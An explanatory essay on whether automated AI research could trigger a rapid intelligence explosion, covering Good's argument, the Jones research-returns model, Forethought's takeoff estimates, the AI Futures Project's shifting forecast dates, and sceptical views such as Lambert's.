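# Whether a rapid AI intelligence explosion is plausible, and how diffusion and governance affect the forecast

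## What an intelligence explosion is and how it is modelled

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems themselves, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This wording follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by academic computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research or do it faster. The loop can speed up, run at a steady pace or peter out, and much of the dispute is about which of these to expect.

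### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any person.
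3. People designed the first such machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The same holds for its successor, and for the successor's successor.
5. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left the third and fourth steps implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled them out. The argument depends most on the first step. A machine that outperformed everyone at chess, medicine and law but could not design machines would not start an intelligence explosion, because its abilities would not help make the next machine.

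These steps alone don't establish Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pointed out that the argument also needs what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He listed several ways this could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, it might be only loosely related to design skill, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, every machine designs a better one and the first four steps hold, but the fifth fails because the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

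In 2019, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones re-examined Good's claim with an equation in which a single number determines the returns to accumulated capability, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues recount in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth decays towards zero if returns are decreasing, and capability goes to infinity in finite time if they are increasing.

### The loops through software and chips

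AI can contribute to further AI progress through several feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and code, which yield more capable systems on the same chips. In the chip-design loop, AI helps engineers design chips that do more computation for the money. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help factories make more chips. In the financial loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

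Most current work concentrates on software, mainly because it can improve faster than hardware. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They add that AI systems are rapidly improving at the kind of work that produces software advances. Software also gets attention for a policy reason. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) observes that most proposals for governing AI work through hardware, by tracking chips or setting thresholds of computing power. Many of those rules would not cover an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The term "software intelligence explosion" for this scenario comes from the same report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Software here includes a model's architecture,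 training methods and data, as well as the surrounding programs ("scaffolding") that let a model use tools or work as an agent.

The hardware loops also matter. Davidson and colleagues find that diminishing returns have historically been much milder in hardware research than in other sectors. In their model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive economic growth as automating a task in final goods production. Modellers hold chips constant to isolate the fastest loop, but they don't expect chips to stay constant in practice.

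### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

People usually call the feedback loop "recursive self-improvement", but they mean very different things by the term. A July 2026 note from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, sorts the uses by how strong the feedback has to be. Some writers include any case where models' capabilities feed back into how models improve. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for full autonomy, where AI systems build their successors entirely by themselves.

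*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), the longer survey behind the note, collects terms from more than two dozen publications since Good and finds that most were coined once and never used again. Even Clark uses the phrase in two ways: a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor on its own, and a "prosaic" version, in which there is only a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from the technical literature for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to AI systems conducting AI research.

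Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on how it is defined. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. By that definition, it was under way by 2022, when researchers used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a core operation in neural networks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is stricter. Each system must help to produce a successor that is better at making further improvements, and such gains must continue along a whole sequence of systems. By Favaro and Clark's standard, recursive self-improvement had not happened by June 2026.

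Full autonomy does not guarantee acceleration. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow as good ideas ran out. Progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the work.

For this reason Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the phrase as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead. AI progress has this property when AI systems are enough to keep it speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or chips. The proviso matters because those inputs have grown very fast. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and a speed-up that depends on the next delivery of chips does not pass the test. (The same paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is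 much stricter than years of progress in months.)

### The standard model

Most quantitative work on the software loop starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is software quality, which researchers usually measure by how little computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Matching its performance in the first phase of training took 1/700 as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019, so A rose 700-fold by this measure. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is effective research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good and how fast they are.

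The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. Researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.8, doubling the research effort multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.74. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is called the fishing-out effect. If β is 1 and effort stays fixed, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

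Research effort must therefore keep rising for A to grow at a steady percentage rate. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of doublings of software quality that each doubling of research effort will sustain. If r is 2, doubling the workforce doubles A twice, and if r is one half, the workforce must double twice for A to double once.

So far the number of researchers has been set outside the model. Under full automation it depends on A, and Chan and colleagues use two cases to explain why. In the first, all software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI systems. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run, so E doubles whenever A doubles. In the second, all progress makes training more efficient, so the developer gets smarter systems rather than more of them. E still grows in proportion to A if the effective number of researchers rises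 in line with these gains in capability. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable, and it is the weakest step in the derivation, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers are worth one brilliant one.

If we grant the assumption, E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

and the percentage growth rate of A is c A^(λ−β). Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β, which is to say on whether r is above 1. One doubling of A doubles the automated workforce, and a doubled workforce sustains r further doublings. The table works through three invented cases. In each, λ is 0.8, research is fully automated and the first doubling takes six months.

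| β | r = λ/β | Length of tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 1.7 months | 35 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. In the top row, progress continues but slows. In the middle row, it is exponential, continuing at the same percentage rate for as long as the conditions last. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take only 46 months in total. In the model, software quality therefore becomes infinite at month 46. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and takes the infinity as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over earlier. A leading candidate is the time that one round of the loop takes. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually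 drop below 1 because progress will run into computational and physical limits.

The value of r indicates whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.3, r is again 1.33, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 87%, because the pace depends on the difference between λ and β.

An r below 1 is also compatible with a very large burst of progress. Suppose that in the top row full automation arrives overnight and multiplies research effort by thirty. Progress becomes about fifteen times faster at first, and the ten doublings take around eight months instead of the five years they would have taken at the old pace of one every six months. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. This seems too strong given their own definition of an explosion as years of advances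 in months or less, because a big enough one-off jump would produce progress that fast for a while.

The threshold of 1 for r applies only when automation is complete. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which adds the direct effect of existing software on new discoveries to its indirect effect through AI capabilities. In the notation used here, if a 1% rise in A raises research effort by s percent, acceleration requires s times r to exceed 1. With full automation, s is 1. If s is only one half because people still do much of the work, r has to be above 2. An estimate of r above 1 therefore implies that progress would accelerate after full automation, but it does not show that AI is accelerating its own progress today.

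Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, but from here on r always means λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1 and they are equal when β is 1. They can otherwise differ. In the bottom row of the table, λ/β is 1.33 and Ord's quantity is 1.2.

### Two meanings of diffusion

Forecasters often say that "diffusion" will blunt an intelligence explosion, but the word can mean two things. Chan and colleagues use it for the spread of capabilities, as other developers and countries catch up with the leader, and suggest that this could help preserve checks on power. Cunningham and colleagues use it for adoption, as organisations put AI to use. They note that even if AI could do all of a company's research at the same cost as people, people might still hold the jobs because of "slow diffusion or regulation".

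Capability spread and adoption can change independently. Ten companies in four countries might have equally strong systems that hardly any business uses, or one company might be far ahead of everyone and sell to the whole world. Capability spread mostly affects who has an explosion and how long a lead lasts. Adoption by hospitals and banks affects how much people outside the industry notice, but it hardly affects the software loop, which only needs the AI developer to use AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration of this kind, in which AI gets better and better at improving algorithms while economic output does not accelerate. Slow adoption does weaken the financial loop, because lower sales leave less money for chips.

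### The assumption about governance

Every forecast also depends on assumptions about what governments and companies will choose to do. Forethought's analysis explicitly describes what happens "by default", if each company pursues its perceived short-term interests and no social factors slow the pace, and it allows that powerful stakeholders might coordinate to avoid that path. Chalmers qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", which include disinclination and active prevention as well as disasters such as nuclear war. A forecast that states no such condition usually rests on a political prediction that nobody will intervene.

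In the standard model, the assumption is part of the equation E = kA. The constant k depends on how much computing power a developer gives to its automated researchers, which a board or a law could change. For the case in the bottom row of the table, a rule that halved this computing power would make every doubling take about 1.7 times as long, so ten doublings would take five years instead of three. Progress would still accelerate, because r would be the same. If a rule instead froze total research effort at its current level, E would no longer rise with A. Each doubling would then take about one and a half times as long as the one before it, even with r still at 1.33.

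## The case for an explosion within a few years, and the forecasts built on it

People who expect an intelligence explosion soon usually start from the claim that AI will take over AI research before most other work. Chan and colleagues give four reasons for this: the work is mostly digital, much of it has clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a major edge over its rivals, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own researchers work. To estimate when this could happen, they extrapolate METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster rate continues, AI systems will be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028. Chan and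 colleagues call the extrapolation tentative, but they take the possibility of full automation within a few years seriously.

### The automated workforce

Once an AI system can do an expert researcher's job, its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that number for OpenAI by dividing the amount of text its chips can generate in a day by the amount that corresponds to one researcher's working day. They count text in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

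10 trillion tokens per day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

The 500,000 figure is the average number of tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. This could easily be wrong, because the benchmark shows how much models wrote during a working day, which may be far less than they would need to write to match a good researcher. But even a large error need not change the conclusion much. If expert-level work cost a hundred times as much, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 and the low end to 20,000, which is still several times the human staff.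 The cost would have to be about ten thousand times higher before the central estimate fell to 2,000. Running costs also drop quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better chips. At those rates, falling prices would offset a hundredfold higher cost in eight months to two years.

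The calculation also assumes that the automated researchers get all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, with none left for customers. If they got only a tenth of those chips, there would be 2 million researchers instead of 20 million.

It is much harder to say what such a workforce would achieve. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case, suggesting that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked at a tenth of the speed. This is a good reason to think that research labour matters, since a company that lost nine in ten of its staff would drop some of its best projects. But it is weak evidence about the effect of adding millions of researchers, because the company would have to find useful work for them and would still have the same chips for experiments.

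The AI workforce would also improve itself. Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think this loop would differ because AI would do more of the work, so each software advance would speed up a larger share of the research that leads to the next one. With research fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

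They list four frictions that could stop the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They are fairly optimistic about diminishing returns, and calculate from published estimates of r that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. For tasks that resist automation, they have only a theoretical result that fast enough automation elsewhere could compensate. They suggest avoiding long training runs by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but they don't know how far this can go. They conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion that fits the existing evidence, but that as of September 2026 the productivity gains from AI had not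 yet reached the level needed to set it off.

### How big the jump would be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the most detailed estimate of what happens after full automation. In its scenario, a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. A company with a thousand researchers would then have the equivalent of 900,000, less than half the low end of Chan and colleagues' range. The stock of chips stays fixed, and three parameters determine the result.

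The first is the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times faster than it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The median already allows for heavy diminishing returns. A 900-fold increase in labour is almost ten doublings and an eightfold speed-up is only three, so each doubling of the workforce adds about a quarter to the pace. Most of Forethought's evidence supports a larger speed-up. It cites five AI researchers whose answers imply a tenfold speed-up in software when they were asked for a total, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. This evidence is weak because it comes from five people guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, and their two estimates differ by almost a factor of three.

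The second parameter is r, the returns to research effort. Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for the fixed supply of chips for experiments. It concludes that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating further after the initial speed-up.

The third is how far software is from its limits. Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient (6 to 16 factors of ten) before reaching them. Roughly the first four factors of ten would make AI training as efficient as human learning. The rest would come from better data and learning algorithms than people have, and Forethought admits this part involves a lot of guesswork.

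In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates until software is about 46 times better, then slows. In the median case, then, most of the rapid progress comes from the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software has recently accounted for half of all AI progress, so a year of software progress at eight times its old pace would deliver four years of overall progress even with r at exactly 1.

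Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. It found about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 40% chance of that much within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances were about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, or from that version to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works, or far more room for improvement than Forethought expects.

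These numbers depend on both cautious and aggressive assumptions. Holding chips constant is cautious, but the scenario has no pauses for people to understand what the AI systems have built, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and experiment compute, which lets extra labour compensate considerably for a shortage of chips. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific figures. The model also gives no dates, because it measures time from the day of full automation.

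### How the AI Futures Model arrives at dates

The best-known dated forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario it called its best guess of how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, and the story then splits into "race" and "slowdown" endings.

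A supporter of the scenario, commenting on the newsletter Interconnects, argued that AI will plausibly automate research engineering within a few years. From then, the commenter said, people without AI assistance would need perhaps five more years to build AI that could do all of AI research, but they would have that assistance. Forethought notes that the scenario's supporting research estimated a fivefold speed-up from such coding systems, which would shorten the five years to one.

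The group replaced the scenario's original forecasting models in December 2025. The new model, which the group introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has three stages: AI first automates coding, then research taste (skill in choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue), and then the intelligence explosion follows. The group tracks four milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
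- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

To estimate when the first milestone will be reached, the model projects effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. The projection accounts for trends in chips and staff and for the help that AI already gives to research. The modellers originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. They chose a time horizon that they thought would correspond to an Automated Coder, then extrapolated the historical relationship between effective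 compute and time horizons to that length.

The answer depends heavily on that choice. Suppose that AI could complete three-hour tasks in April 2026 and that an Automated Coder must complete tasks that take a person a month of working time. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, AI meets that requirement in September 2027. If the requirement is a year of working time and the doubling time is seven months, AI meets it in autumn 2031. Nobody knows which requirement is right, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledged that an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite time horizon.

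They therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters guess would correspond to full coding automation. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder required an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

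This is more transparent than the time-horizon method, but the present uplift is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because of who took part, while the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey was 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the true figure in August was 1.2, and September 2027 if it was 4.

The full model has many more parameters, which each forecaster sets separately. One is how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's, which Lifland put at about four times in August. Each forecaster also decides how much weight to give the three methods, then adjusts the model's output by hand. Lifland moved the Automated Coder's date later to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model, but sped up the progress after it because the model leaves out the automation of chip research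 and production. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

The results differ widely. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The model mainly makes each forecaster's assumptions explicit and consistent with one another, and those assumptions still depend on the forecaster's judgement.

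All these dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The group did not make this clear until August. Before then, some members had made that assumption, although the documentation implied that they allowed for political and other delays.

### How the dates moved

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one its authors considered most likely for superhuman AI, but their medians were somewhat later. The title led many readers to think they expected it in 2027. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030.

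The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the technology editor 一色 (2026), reported central dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Part of the delay came from a correction to the model rather than a change of mind. The old model's output for the superhuman coder was December 2028, a date Lifland had never fully believed.

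The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch attributes the first of these changes to rapid progress at Anthropic. The table gives median dates.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | 2029 | early 2030s |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
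| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first-quarter figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November change was the most dramatic, because it put a harder milestone earlier than the date Lifland had given for the easier one three months before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

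Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large by November a chance of under 4%. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to produce new dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

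| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much extra uplift each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
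| Extrapolation of labour uplift as reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, since most of them rely on recent data from a single company. The earliest date is also the least reliable, because it comes from the few simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress this much, which combine assumptions the forecasters had considered unlikely. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predictions moved later. The model's failure to predict November might mean that its assumptions were too pessimistic, or that METR's estimate is too high. METR would not be surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's error and reached no strong conclusion.

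Other specialists drew similar conclusions from the same evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

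### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Larger and more varied groups of forecasters have given much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars). The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

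The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's new dates for when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

The 2027 and 2047 forecasts are for different milestones, so the twenty-year gap between them doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research, whereas the panel's milestone covers law, medicine, management and everything else people do mainly with their heads. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second decades later if they thought skill at AI research would not carry over quickly to other work.

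The better comparison is with Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as demanding as the panel's milestone. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of reaching it before 2028, about two decades before the panel's median dates. The panel answered before METR's November assessment, and some of its members may have changed their minds since, but Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder was already much earlier than the panel's date for professional work in general. Much of the difference must come from the feedback loop, which the AI Futures Model simulates explicitly and which panellists were free to discount.

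In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects to the data behind the short timelines. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real research is messier. He points to figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

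This is a serious objection to forecasts that rely on time horizons, but it has less force against the November update, which relies mainly on the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released comparable figures, so the optimists and the sceptics are to some extent describing different companies.

### How past forecasts have fared

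In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the figure to about 75%, and by August the group was giving a range of 70–90%.

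Individual results differed widely from the average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. A mistake in the original graph complicated the grading of the forecast for METR's time horizons. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace a corrected version would have shown.

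The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that uplift was at only 17% of its predicted pace. This is a strong criticism because uplift drives the loop. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to a revised starting point, since they now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they believed at the time. By November, the group was describing the acceleration due to AI as five months ahead of the scenario. A swing from far behind to ahead in nine months could mean that AI's contribution grew extremely fast in 2026. It could also mean that surveys, subjective estimates and METR's assessment measure different things, in which case neither figure is much evidence of whether the scenario is on track.

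Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored a wider range of forecasters in October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous eighteen months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took six to eighteen.

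Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, which was higher than most forecasts. The score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one.

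The panel's more recent answers have had the same problem. Its median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, and Todd notes that AI had already reached 3 hours in April.

This record is a good reason to discount the panel's later dates, but it doesn't show that the earliest dates are right. Many of the forecasts Todd scored were about benchmarks and revenue, where a forecaster could do well by assuming that the fast trend since 2024 would continue. An intelligence explosion requires the trend to steepen, and forecasters have hardly any record of predicting that correctly. Even well-informed specialists missed the acceleration of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating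 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Forecasts of politics have done worse than forecasts of technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Kokotajlo made before he joined OpenAI, and found that the technical claims had held up but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones had not. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this in August. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

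## The case that the acceleration would fade

Most sceptics about an intelligence explosion accept that AI is speeding up AI research, but expect the speed-up to weaken before it compresses years of progress into months. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. The report comes from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy specialists. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

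People debating whether the acceleration would fade often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation differently. The acceleration might fade even as AI does more and more of the research, because each round of progress yields too little to drive the next. Or progress might follow Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slow parts of a system limit the speed of the whole. If AI writes all the code but can't come up with research programmes, the field moves only as fast as people come up with them. A third possibility is an "expanding pie", in which research keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. Progress could then be very rapid, but people would remain central to it.

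### Lambert on how laboratories work

Nathan Lambert's doubts come from his experience training language models. His *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025), a reply to *AI 2027*, argues that research is much messier than writing code or making a program run faster. Researchers explore the data, build intuitions and sometimes start a large training run on little more than a hunch. When Lambert and his colleagues trained Tülu 3, they found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find. An AI agent told to improve the mathematics score would have had no obvious reason to try those examples.

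By March 2026, Lambert thought AI had become much more useful. He wrote in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that coding assistants were making very hard technical problems approachable, and he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition.

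One reason to expect the acceleration to fade is that AI is best at improving a single number, such as a model's error rate on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a newly trained model into a useful product, lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searches for better model designs automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

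Lambert also doubts that a company could make good use of thousands of agents on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and he expects AI managers to have the same difficulty. Company politics is a smaller obstacle because executives decide which projects get chips and are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI systems working alone.

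The supporter of *AI 2027* who replied to Lambert's 2025 article agreed with much of this, and expected automated engineering to make progress only about three times as fast. In the scenario, the larger gains come later, from systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. A developer runs 200,000 copies of such a system at 40 times human speed, and progress becomes about 25 times faster. Lambert's examples are good evidence that such systems are hard to build, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once someone had built one. His point about managing agents is more relevant to that question, because a company could have excellent automated researchers and still struggle to divide the work among them.

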